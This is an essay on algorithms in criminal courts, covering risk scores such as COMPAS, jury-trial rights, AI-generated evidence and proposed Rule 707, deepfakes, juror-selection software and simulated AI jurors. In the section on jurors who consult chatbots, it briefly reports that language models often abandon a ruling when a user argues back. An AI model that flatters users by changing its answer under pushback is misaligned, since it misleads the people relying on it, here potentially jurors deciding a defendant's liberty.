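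Loomis's case gives reason to doubt that this will work, because his report already had a warning, and the prosecutor and judge both used the score in a way that was hard to reconcile with it. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted" because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

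The warning also gives judges little they can act on. Suppose a judge reads that the tool may overrate minority defendants and then sees a high score for a Black man. She doesn't know whether his score is too high, or by how much. She would be using his race to set his sentence if she lowered the score because he is Black, but the warning has no effect if she leaves the score alone. A warning that gave the reoffending rate for people with his score in her own county would be more useful, though it would still describe a group.

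Most research on risk tools found that they changed judges' decisions only modestly, so judges may obey them automatically less often than Citron feared. That research did not test the Wisconsin warning, and no published experiment appears to have compared sentences given by judges who read the warning with those given by judges who did not.

The requirement to give independent reasons looks stronger, but the court accepted the trial judge's statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that he would have imposed exactly the same one without the score. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* finds this reasoning paradoxical, because a score has little point if a judge may use it only when it makes no difference, and if it does make a difference, the defendant has a reason to complain about the secrecy.

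Judges may also be unable to tell whether a score changed their decision. Most decisions in the Dane County trial would have been the same without the score, but a judge looking back at one decision has no comparison group. If judges wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, an appeal court could check whether the sentence changed afterwards.

Two justices in Loomis's case wanted firmer language. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges could consider COMPAS but could not rely on it, and criticised her colleagues for using the two words interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused a brief from the company that made COMPAS.

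*Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* describes *State v. Walls* (2017), in which a Kansas judge used a risk assessment to set probation conditions but refused to give the defendant the complete document. The appeals court found a breach of due process, because he could not dispute facts he had never seen. This decision is compatible with *Loomis*. A defendant must be able to see what officials recorded about him, but in Wisconsin he has no right to see how the software turns that information into a score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017.

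### Which facts belong to the jury?

Loomis did not argue that a jury should have decided how dangerous he was. Under American law, that argument would almost certainly have failed, because his sentence stayed below the maximum for the crimes he had admitted. The right to a jury depends on the range of sentences open to the judge, and a judge can raise or lower a sentence by a very large amount within that range.

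The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Erlinger v. United States* (2024) that crimes in the early United States ordinarily carried a specific punishment, so a jury that found the facts also fixed the sentence. Even when early statutes let judges choose within a range, the range depended on facts the jurors had found. In the twentieth century, legislatures began to let judges find extra facts that allowed heavier punishments. Since *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Court has struck down a series of these arrangements.

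| Case | Range before the judge's finding | What the judge found | Range after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apprendi* (2000) | Up to 10 years | Racial bias as a motive | Up to 20 years |
| *Blakely* (2004) | 49 to 53 months | Deliberate cruelty | Up to 10 years |
| *Booker* (2005) | 17½ to nearly 22 years | More drugs, and obstruction of justice | 30 years to life |
| *Alleyne* (2013) | 5 years to life | That the defendant had brandished a gun | 7 years to life |
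| *Erlinger* (2024) | Up to 10 years | Earlier burglaries on at least three occasions | 15 years to life |

In each case the judge had used a lower standard of proof than a criminal jury would, usually asking only whether the fact was more likely than not to be true. The Supreme Court requires a jury to find a fact that raises the maximum or minimum sentence unanimously and beyond reasonable doubt, unless the defendant admits it.

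*Blakely* extended the rule from the maximum written into the statute to the top of a binding range set by guidelines. *Booker* applied it to the federal guidelines, but the Court remedied the problem by making them advisory. Federal judges still calculate a range from facts they find themselves, and they may depart from it. Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026) describes a current case in which Kendrick Beaird faced a higher federal range because his handgun had a 17-round magazine. The Supreme Court agreed in April to hear the case, but the dispute is over how courts should interpret the guidelines, not over a jury's right to decide the facts about the gun.

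In *Erlinger*, the trial judge thought five years would be a fair sentence for Paul Erlinger, who had possessed a gun illegally. But the judge also found that Erlinger had committed burglaries on at least three separate occasions when he was 18, which triggered a minimum of 15 years. The Supreme Court held that only a jury could decide whether the burglaries happened on separate occasions or in a single episode.

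The main exception is for earlier convictions. A judge can find, without a jury, that the defendant has one and which crime it was for. In *Erlinger*, the Court called this a "narrow exception" and refused to let judges use it to decide how someone had committed the earlier offences. Colorado Politics' *SCOTUS decision on ‘3 strikes’ sentences does not benefit defendants* (2026) reports that a Colorado appeals court refused in May to apply *Erlinger* to a man sentenced before the ruling, because it changed who decides rather than what the law punishes.

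### From three years to six, and from ten to fifteen

Suppose a crime carries a sentence of zero to ten years. A judge has three years in mind, sees a score that puts the defendant at high risk of reoffending, and imposes six. The score has doubled the sentence, but the defendant has no right to a jury on whether he is dangerous, because the verdict already allowed anything up to ten years.

Now suppose a legislature lets the judge impose up to 15 years on anyone found to be "high risk". Under the logic of *Apprendi*, a jury would have to make that finding. The rule would arguably apply even if the judge imposed only five years, because the constitutional problem is raising the limit. The first defendant could therefore spend longer in prison because of a prediction than the second, even though only the second would have a jury decide whether they were high risk.

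A legislature could also try to avoid the jury by rewriting the second law to set the maximum at 15 years for everyone and order judges not to exceed ten unless the defendant is high risk. Courts would probably still require a jury, since the effect is the same. But if the law let judges choose any sentence up to 15 years and only allowed them to lower sentences for people with low risk scores, it would probably be valid. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Erlinger* that judges can make findings that reduce punishment.

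Dissenters in *Apprendi* complained that a legislature could get around the rule by raising the maximum sentence for everyone. The majority answered that lawmakers who want to expose high-risk defendants to 15 years without a jury must expose all defendants to 15 years, including sympathetic ones, and voters can object. Under the rule, a defendant also knows the longest sentence he can face before he chooses between a plea and a trial. Both are reasons to enforce the maximum, but doing so doesn't protect a defendant from a bad prediction once the legislature has set a wide range.

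The jury rule has never been applied to a statute quite like this one, so a state might argue that "high risk" is a prediction, while the earlier cases were about past events. That distinction is weak if the prediction has the same effect on the maximum, and Texas already requires jurors to make such a prediction. A state might instead rely on the exception for earlier convictions, since most risk scores depend mainly on criminal history. But the Public Safety Assessment also counts age, pending charges and missed hearings, which are not convictions. Even a score based entirely on convictions would add a conclusion about the future.

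How much the jury had to decide would depend on the wording of the law. If jurors had to find that the defendant would commit another crime, a risk score could almost never be enough, since only 30 percent of people with even Boone County's highest score were arrested again. If they had to find that he posed a "high risk", they could be sure the chance was 30 percent and still disagree about whether that was high. If they had to find only that the software had rated him as high risk, they would just be confirming the rating. A defendant would then need a due process argument about the tool, much like the one Loomis lost.

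Guilty pleas complicate this further, because a defendant can admit that he carried a gun but can't know that he will commit a crime in three years' time. Prosecutors could still ask him to accept the label as part of a plea bargain, and most defendants would never reach the jury that was supposed to decide it.

### Was sentencing ever the jury's job?

Supporters of the present rule reply that using a score to choose a sentence within the legal range does not reduce the jury's role. Judges have long based sentences on information that jurors never heard. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence imposed by a judge after the jury had recommended life. The judge had relied partly on burglaries for which the defendant had no conviction. A judge who refuses probation because a man seems likely to offend again is already making a prediction, and a score may make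 that prediction more reliable.

There are also practical reasons to leave the matter to judges. Jurors who learn about a defendant's criminal record before deciding guilt may convict him because of it. In *Erlinger*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that juries are poorly suited to detailed questions about a defendant's past. The majority answered that jurors decide harder questions every day, and that a court can split the trial so that they hear about the record only after a conviction. Split trials would take more time and would not help the great majority of defendants, who plead guilty.

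The reply is right about the constitutional rule, but it overstates the history. When a conviction carried a fixed penalty, jurors effectively chose the sentence with their verdict. Texas and a few other states still let juries set prison terms in ordinary felony cases. So it is legislatures that decide whether to give the choice to judges, and they could decide differently for predictions.

It also treats the judge's hunch and the software's score alike. A judge who thinks a defendant is dangerous can explain why, and an appeal court can examine the explanation. A score depends on weights and cut-offs chosen by people who never appear in court. This is a good argument for disclosure and local testing, but a weaker one for a jury, because twelve people who cannot see the formula can question it no better than one judge can.

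### When jurors have to predict violence

In a brief in Loomis's case, the State of Wisconsin described his COMPAS report as "predictions of Eric L. Loomis's future dangerousness". Texas has asked jurors to judge future dangerousness since the 1970s. After convicting someone of capital murder, they must decide whether there is "a probability" that he would commit violent crimes that make him a continuing threat to society. All twelve must find beyond reasonable doubt that there is before a judge can impose a death sentence. If they can't agree, the sentence is life without parole.

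The Supreme Court upheld this system in *Jurek v. Texas* (1976). It acknowledged that predicting behaviour is difficult but pointed out that judges and parole boards must do it too. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), two psychiatrists had told the jury that Thomas Barefoot would be violent again, though neither had examined him. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times in three. The majority allowed the testimony anyway, trusting the defence to expose its weaknesses and the jurors to weigh them, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984.

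Later research does little to support that trust. In *Deadly Speculation* (2004), the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, looked at 155 prisoners whom prosecution experts had called dangerous. Only 5 percent later committed a serious assault in prison. In *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (1989), Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen compared former death-row prisoners in Texas with capital murderers who had received life sentences, and found that the two groups behaved much alike.

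These studies mostly measured behaviour under close guard, so they can't show what the same men would have done if free. But the alternative to execution was a long time in prison, so prison violence is a reasonable test. Much of the error arises because such violence is rare. Suppose five in every 100 such prisoners would commit a serious assault, and jurors identify four of them but also wrongly pick out a fifth of the other 95. They would label 23 men dangerous, 19 of them wrongly.

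Jurors can also hear a prediction that no court should allow. At Duane Buck's trial in Texas in 1997, a psychologist called by his own lawyer testified that being Black increased the probability of future violence. The jury sentenced Buck to death. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because his lawyer had made his defence constitutionally inadequate by presenting that evidence. The psychologist had stated in court that he treated race as a risk factor, so the courts could eventually correct the damage. If race had been one weight in a secret formula, Buck's later lawyers might not have found it.

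In Texas, a single juror can prevent the finding. Loomis never had that protection, though it does not make the prediction more accurate.

### Canada and England leave the finding to officials and judges

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada focused on whether anyone had checked the tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five assessments that the prison service used to estimate his risk of violence and reoffending, arguing that their developers had tested them mainly on people who were not Indigenous. The court rejected his constitutional claims but held that the service had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. Officials had known about the concern since 2000 and kept using the tools without finding out whether it was justified.

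Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased against him, which would have been nearly impossible without the research that the service had failed to do. The Canadian court declared the lack of research itself unlawful, whereas the Wisconsin court, which knew that its state had no completed validation study, responded with a warning. The Canadian ruling concerned decisions inside prison, such as security level and preparation for parole, and did not bar the tools or change Ewert's sentence. Still, a duty to test a tool does more to address its errors than warning judges that they may exist.

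In England and Wales, a judge alone decides whether an offender is dangerous. If the man in the robbery case were convicted, the judge could consider whether he posed a significant risk of serious harm to the public through further listed offences. A probation officer's report might include a risk score, but the judge would not have to accept it. If the judge found him dangerous and the other conditions were met, the judge could impose an extended sentence. The Parole Board would then decide whether to release him before the end of his prison term. For a violent offence, the sentence could also add up to five years of supervision after that term.

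An American court might well require a jury for that finding, because it makes a heavier kind of sentence available. English law has no equivalent of the *Apprendi* rule and relies on the judge's stated reasons and an appeal to protect the defendant.

### New law in Virginia, and an open question

Virginia passed one of the few recent American statutes that deal directly with predictions at sentencing. During the 2025 debate, Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in the state Senate, compared predictive tools to the film *Minority Report*, according to WMRA (2025). He objected to decisions based on what software predicts and "not what the person actually did".

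An earlier version of the bill from the Virginia General Assembly would have barred any decision made "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* reports that Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back with a recommendation on human oversight. The law that took effect on 1 July 2025 requires the judge or other responsible person to make the decision, and forbids making one "without the involvement of a human decision-maker" (Virginia Code, 2025).

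The change of wording may matter for a judge who adopts every score without thinking. She would have broken the earlier version, though she could have avoided this by mentioning one other factor. Under the final version, a defendant would have to argue that she had not really made the decision herself. The law also lets defendants challenge a prediction in any way that existing law permits, but it gives them no new right to see the formula. It does not limit how far a score can move a sentence within the range.

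A pending case could narrow what federal judges may consider at sentencing. SCOTUSblog's *Ghanem v. United States* describes a petition, filed in February 2026 and still pending that April, which asks the Supreme Court to stop judges from increasing punishment because of conduct that the defendant never admitted and no jury found proved. The rule would cover charges that prosecutors dropped or on which a jury acquitted the defendant. Such a rule might have helped Loomis with the shooting, which he always denied, but it would not clearly have helped him with his COMPAS score, because a forecast is not a finding that he had done anything.

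## Can jurors weigh evidence made by AI, and does AI affect who sits and what they read?

Courts give risk scores to judges, but jurors also see evidence that software helped produce. Some lawyers use software to choose which citizens sit on the jury, and jurors can ask a chatbot about the case outside court.

### How software's output reaches the jury

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software on DNA that an analyst cannot interpret by eye, such as a trace that several people left on a door handle. According to *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024), the analyst enters the profile from the trace, the defendant's profile, an estimate of how many people contributed, and two competing explanations. For example, the first might be that the defendant and two strangers left the DNA, and the second that three strangers did. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which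 is how many times more probable the laboratory's results would be under the first explanation than under the second. The developers of one such program claim that 80 percent of certified American laboratories use it, have bought it or are checking that it works for them.

Jurors can easily misread this ratio. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 and any of 10,000 men in the town could have left the trace. Before the DNA result, the odds that a particular man left it are 1 to 9,999. The result multiplies those odds by 1,000, to about 1 to 10, or a 9 percent chance. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to ten men, the same result would raise the chance to about 99 percent. A juror who takes "a thousand times more probable" to mean that the defendant is almost certainly guilty has ignored the odds before the DNA result and has also assumed that whoever left the DNA committed the crime.

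The ratio also depends on the program. In 2023 William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, described a federal case in which two programs analysed the same DNA. Both results supported the explanation that the defendant had not contributed to it, but one program gave a ratio of 24 and the other at least 1.2 million.

Face matching often influences a trial without being presented as evidence. Suppose police investigating the street robbery had a still from a shop camera. An officer would choose the image, perhaps edit it, and run it against a database of known faces. The program would list similar faces, and the officer would decide whether any of them was the robber. Many American police departments treat the result only as a lead, so the jurors may hear only from a witness who later picked the suspect out of a line-up. But a program that searches a million faces will usually find someone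 who looks like the robber, even if the robber is not in the database. The witness may then pick out that person because of the same resemblance.

AI can also alter evidence. In 2024 a judge in Washington State excluded a phone video of a fatal shooting that the defence had sharpened with AI. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) quotes the judge's objection that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in 2021, the defence objected to prosecutors zooming in on a video on an iPad. The judge wanted proof that zooming did not alter the image, and the prosecutors played the video without zooming in.

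A party can also give jurors a summary of records that are too long to examine in court, as long as the other side can inspect the originals. The federal rules do not distinguish between a summary by a paralegal and one by a language model. Jurors, like a judge who reads only the summary, cannot spot an omission, so they depend on a defence lawyer with enough time to read the originals.

### The proposed Rule 707

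Once a judge admits evidence, the jurors decide how much to believe it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 makes the judge screen expert witnesses more strictly than most others. Before an expert can testify, the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied.

A party may be able to avoid this test by presenting software's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the chair of the committee that drafts these rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face-matching program and has no idea how it works. The rule against hearsay offers little help. It excludes many statements by people who are not in court because lawyers cannot cross-examine them, but lawyers could not cross-examine a program even in court.

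The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice voting against, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee revised the draft a year later.

| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it | The same kind of evidence, but only from AI |
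| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof |
| Test | Rule 702's requirements | The same requirements, written out in full |
| Expert to explain the system | Not required | Ordinarily required, but a judge can accept other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Warning to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | Required |

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many people objected to the phrase "machine-generated". WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, pointed out that the phrase, read literally, would cover a computer printout. The revised version defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition is still broad and arguably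 covers even the Public Safety Assessment.

Others argued that the rule was premature. A witness at a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because some AI evidence, such as face matching, does not use generative AI, and trial judges often rule on evidence without publishing an opinion.

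Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions influenced the drafting, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The revision partly addresses the critics' concern by normally requiring an expert before a judge can admit the evidence. Once it is admitted, however, the party could still present it to the jury without the expert. The draft note therefore suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

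The committee also had to decide how to treat programs that nobody can explain. Minutes in the agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) record that a judge asked how the output of such a program could go before a jury when somebody's liberty was at stake. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, compared the program to a sniffer dog. Nobody knows how the dog reaches its conclusion, but a court can admit the evidence if the dog was properly trained and was accurate on 800 earlier occasions. The comparison works only if the program was tested on material like that in the case. A program that matches passport photographs well may do badly with a dark, blurred still, and under the draft note judges should check for this difference.

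In May the committee decided not to seek comments on the revision until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

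### When a party says that a recording is fake

Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone accepts came from AI. A deepfake, a recording that someone fabricated with AI and presents as real, raises the question of whether the evidence is genuine. The current test for authenticity is easy to pass. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and a witness who recognises the people in it is usually enough.

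The committee has a draft Rule 901(c) ready in case it decides the present rule is inadequate. Suppose an American prosecutor has a video of a robbery. The defendant swears it is fake and produces phone records that place him across town. After hearing both sides, the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance the video is genuine. Under the present rule, the jurors would probably see it, because they could reasonably disagree with her. Under the draft, the defendant would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that AI had fabricated the video. The prosecutor would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely genuine than not, so at 40 percent she would exclude it. If she thought the chance was 60 percent, she would admit it, and the defence could still argue to the jurors that it was fake.

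The draft would therefore give the judge part of a decision that now belongs to the jury. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, had gone further, proposing that judges alone decide whether evidence is authentic, because early studies suggested that jurors cannot detect deepfakes. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports her view that the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand". Capra argues more modestly that judges can learn from the many trials they see, whereas a juror usually sees only one.

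Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice doubted that judges would do any better than jurors if the fakes were so hard to detect. She also asked how anyone could produce the initial evidence against a perfect fake. Capra answered that they could look for clues outside the recording, such as which device it came from and what other files surround it. That is a good answer, but it weakens the case for having judges screen the evidence, since jurors can understand a suspicious file history too. The better argument for screening is that jurors find it hard to disregard a vivid video, even after being persuaded that it may be false.

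American courts have not handled disputes over alleged deepfakes consistently. According to Furman's report, a New York appeal court excluded a video as a deepfake, while a federal court in Virginia allowed a witness's testimony to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. In another case, a defendant claimed that a video showing him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake, and the court left the jury to decide. A false claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake may create enough doubt for an acquittal. Existing rules let judges stop lawyers from telling jurors that nobody can believe a video any more if the lawyers have no evidence about the particular recording.

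Such disputes still seem rare. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. This count misses any fake that nobody questioned, and the draft rule would not catch those either. In October OpenAI warned the committee that courts may have no reliable way to identify deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

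### Do jurors question forensic software?

For a 2024 study, Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, including lawyers and technical specialists. The interviewees said that judges and jurors tended to accept forensic software uncritically. Defence offices relied on expert witnesses to find flaws and explain them in court, but experts were scarce and the offices had little money to hire them. Several interviewees described prosecutors and software companies withdrawing evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the tool closely, which protected that defendant but left the tool untested for the next one.

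The study is good evidence about the obstacles that defence lawyers face but weaker evidence about jurors, because the researchers did not interview any, and defence lawyers may remember the trials they lost better than those they won. Experiments with mock jurors test the claim more directly, though most involve human examiners rather than AI.

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and VanderPlas (2024) varied whether a firearms examiner used a bullet-comparison algorithm. Participants rated the evidence as highly reliable and credible either way, and the ratings were so close to the top of the scale that the researchers could learn little about the algorithm's effect. The high ratings support the complaint that jurors are uncritical, but they do not show that jurors trust software more than people. In an earlier experiment with 897 people, Garrett,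 Crozier and Grady (2020) found participants much less willing to convict on an unfamiliar voice-comparison technique than on fingerprints. Jurors may be just as wary of a new AI tool until they get used to it.

Cross-examination can change verdicts when the lawyer has a specific weakness to expose. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020) gave mock trial transcripts to 1,398 people, who convicted less often when they learned that the forensic examiner had done badly on proficiency tests. In a second experiment, with 1,420 people, cross-examination of an examiner with poor results reduced guilty votes further. The equivalent for software would be an error rate from tests on similar samples, which is the kind of information the defenders struggled to get.

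Opposing experts also help. Mitchell and Garrett (2021) tested three kinds of defence expert on 1,716 adults in a mock trial with fingerprint evidence. All three weakened the prosecution's evidence, but a general explanation of how examiners make mistakes had less effect than an expert's conclusion about the print. A defence team facing DNA software would therefore do better to have someone reanalyse the sample than to call a witness on the limits of algorithms, but it would need access to the data and often to a program.

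These experiments used written or simplified trials, and participants mostly decided alone. No published experiment appears to have tested the committee's suggested warning for AI evidence, so there is little reason to rely on it.

In one English case, cross-examination and an opposing expert did not prevent a wrongful conviction. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000 that was missing from accounts on the Horizon computer system. Her expert suggested that software faults might explain the shortfall, and an engineer from Fujitsu, the system's maker, gave evidence for the prosecution. The Post Office had not disclosed what it knew about Horizon's faults, so the jurors could hardly have weighed them. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so a rule limited to AI would probably not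 have covered it.

### Software that ranks potential jurors

Before an American trial, lawyers or the judge question potential jurors in a process called voir dire. Lawyers can ask the judge to remove anyone who is plainly biased. In most states they can also use a limited number of peremptory strikes to remove people without giving a reason. Wealthy clients have long paid consultants, often tens of thousands of dollars, to advise on these strikes.

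Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, compared three professional consultants with two simple machine-learning models. They recruited 410 mock jurors online. Each juror filled in a questionnaire about their background and attitudes, read about a worker who claimed his employer had wrongly dismissed him, and gave a verdict. The researchers trained the models on data from 273 of the jurors. The consultants and the models then used the questionnaires to predict the verdicts of the other 137.

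The consultants' majority vote correctly predicted the verdicts of 95 of the 137 jurors, or 69.3 percent. The better model, which combined many decision trees, was correct for 112, or 81.8 percent. The other, which based each prediction on jurors with similar answers, was correct for 109. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been correct for 78, so the consultants improved on that guess by 17 jurors and the better model by 34.

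The models had learned from 273 people who had already decided the same case, an advantage that the consultants lacked and few lawyers could reproduce. A lawyer preparing for a new trial would have to pay hundreds of people to read a summary of it first, then hope that real jurors behaved the same way after a live trial and a discussion with 11 others. The researchers also excluded anyone who sided with neither party, and did not test whether the models treated racial groups differently.

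Chatbots are much cheaper, and lawyers are already using them. Prosecutors in Florida accused Tracey Adams, a fire battalion chief who faced up to a year in jail, of stalking a neighbour by swearing at her and playing AC/DC's "Highway to Hell". EIN Presswire's *AI USE IN FLORIDA JURY SELECTION SPARKS DEBATE OVER FAIRNESS* (2026) reports that Adams's lawyers gave ChatGPT and Claude their notes on each potential juror's job, education, pets and views on free speech. The chatbots produced profiles, suggested follow-up questions and predicted who would lead the jury. They also estimated Adams's chance of success, which changed with each combination of jurors and ended at 57 percent. The jurors acquitted Adams in about half an hour.

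One acquittal can't show whether 57 percent was a good estimate or whether the lawyers would have chosen differently on their own. Unlike the models in the experiment, the chatbots had no set of verdicts in the same case to calculate a percentage from. One of the lawyers, Bobby Gonzalez, nevertheless told the reporter that he considered it malpractice not to use AI for a client's benefit, and a lawyer who believes that will find it hard to overrule the ranking.

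### Why a ranking is hard to test for discrimination

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. It later extended the ban to defence lawyers, civil cases and strikes based on sex. A lawyer who suspects discrimination must first point to facts that suggest it, such as strikes against four of the five Black people on the panel. The other lawyer must then give a neutral reason for each strike, and the judge decides whether that reason is the real one.

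This test depends on the lawyer's intention. Suppose a chatbot ranks a Black woman low, and the lawyer strikes her for that reason without thinking about race. The ranking may reflect her neighbourhood or a bad experience with the police, either of which can be closely tied to race. The lawyer can truthfully say he did not intend to discriminate. If he asks the chatbot to explain the ranking, it will probably give a neutral reason, which may not be the real one. The American Bar Association has warned that a lawyer could end up striking jurors for unlawful reasons this way, according to EIN Presswire.

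An outsider could test the ranking by changing only the details that suggest race and running the notes through the chatbot again, many times. But the other side would need the notes and the exact instructions, which lawyers normally keep confidential as part of their trial preparation. Judges can still use the older method of checking whether the lawyer kept white jurors who gave similar answers.

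In Washington and California, judges can reject a peremptory strike if an objective observer could see race as a factor, and the rules treat a juror's distrust of the police as a suspect reason. This standard suits strikes suggested by chatbots better than a test of intent does, because the judge doesn't have to find out what anyone was thinking. Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in 2022. England abolished them in the 1980s, and its courts draw jurors at random and rarely question them about their opinions, so this kind of software has little use there.

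### Jurors who ask a chatbot

Judges tell jurors to decide only on the evidence they hear in court and not to do their own research, because the parties cannot challenge information they do not know the jurors have seen. Jurors have broken this rule by consulting newspapers, dictionaries and search engines, but a chatbot can give them more than isolated facts.

A juror who searches the web for "recklessness" gets pages that weren't written about her case, but if she describes the trial to a chatbot, she can ask whether the defendant was reckless and get an answer about him. That answer will depend on her account of the evidence, which may be wrong or incomplete, and a chatbot that searches the web may add a newspaper report of earlier convictions that the judge had kept from the jury. Suttle and Lillis found that models often abandon a ruling when the user argues back, so she may also mistake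 the chatbot's agreement for confirmation of her view. If she does, she has delegated part of the verdict. If several jurors consult the same chatbot, they may reach the same view, but not independently.

Under English law, it has been a crime since 2015, with up to two years in prison, for jurors to research their case during the trial. The statute lists "asking a question" as a form of research and includes questions about the law, so asking a chatbot to define recklessness would count. The model instruction that American federal judges received in 2020 bans outside research in general terms, but it predates ChatGPT. Some American judges now mention AI tools by name. This is sensible, because a juror may think of a chatbot as a study aid, and search engines now put AI answers above their results whether or not the user wants them.

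Few cases of jurors consulting chatbots have been publicly confirmed, and no court system appears to count them. Earlier cases of jurors doing their own research usually came to light because a juror talked. In 2012 an English court jailed Theodora Dallas for six months after she looked up a defendant online and told her fellow jurors about an earlier allegation against him. One of them reported her, but jurors can't report a colleague who consults a chatbot and doesn't tell them.

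Even when someone reports that a juror used a chatbot, courts are limited in what they can ask. American federal rules let jurors testify that outside information reached them, but usually not how it affected their votes, so a judge must estimate how it would have influenced a typical juror. Unlike a prosecutor's invented citation, the chatbot's influence can't be looked up, because the verdict doesn't record it. A saved conversation would help by showing the exact question and answer, but the court would need a reason to look for it, and the juror may have deleted it.

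## Could a program replace a jury?

No criminal court is known to have replaced a jury with a program, but lawyers already rehearse trials with simulated jurors, which are language models instructed to answer as a juror would. This costs far less than paying a group of local people to hear the case and react. Researchers who tested models as judges could often check the answers against the law. But jurors mostly decide questions the law doesn't answer, such as whether a witness is lying or a man used reasonable force, so researchers usually test how closely a simulated juror imitates people.

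### Do models judge as ordinary people do?

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) of Duke University tested one part of a juror's work, judging what is reasonable. They asked 26 models, all from 2024 or 2025, and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how long a traffic stop should take. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount and the rest estimated the ideal amount. The models estimated only the reasonable amount, 20 times for each question and without giving reasons.

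Most of the models' answers fell within the range of people's answers, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement. But the models' and people's answers differed by more than chance would explain on 23 of the 25 questions. The models' answers also tended to be much more alike than people's. For example, nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a tenant's home.

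The table gives the middle answer to some of the questions on which people and models differed.

| What is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
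| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

On all five, the models' answers were more favourable to the government or to companies. Patel and colleagues did not design the questions to test for this and treat the result as preliminary. They also write that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 90 days and 10.

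The models may have been recalling figures from the law. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A model that repeats a legal figure may sound well informed, but it is not making the judgement the question calls for. Jurors would know the figure only if the judge told them.

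The models' overall pattern of answers was also closer to that of white, male, older and more educated people. These differences were small, and the groups of people differed clearly on only three questions.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested something closer to a trial. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a stereotype and one who contradicted it. Twenty models then played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They chose a charge or "not guilty", once with a statement from the defendant and once without. Wu scored the verdicts from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the most serious crime.

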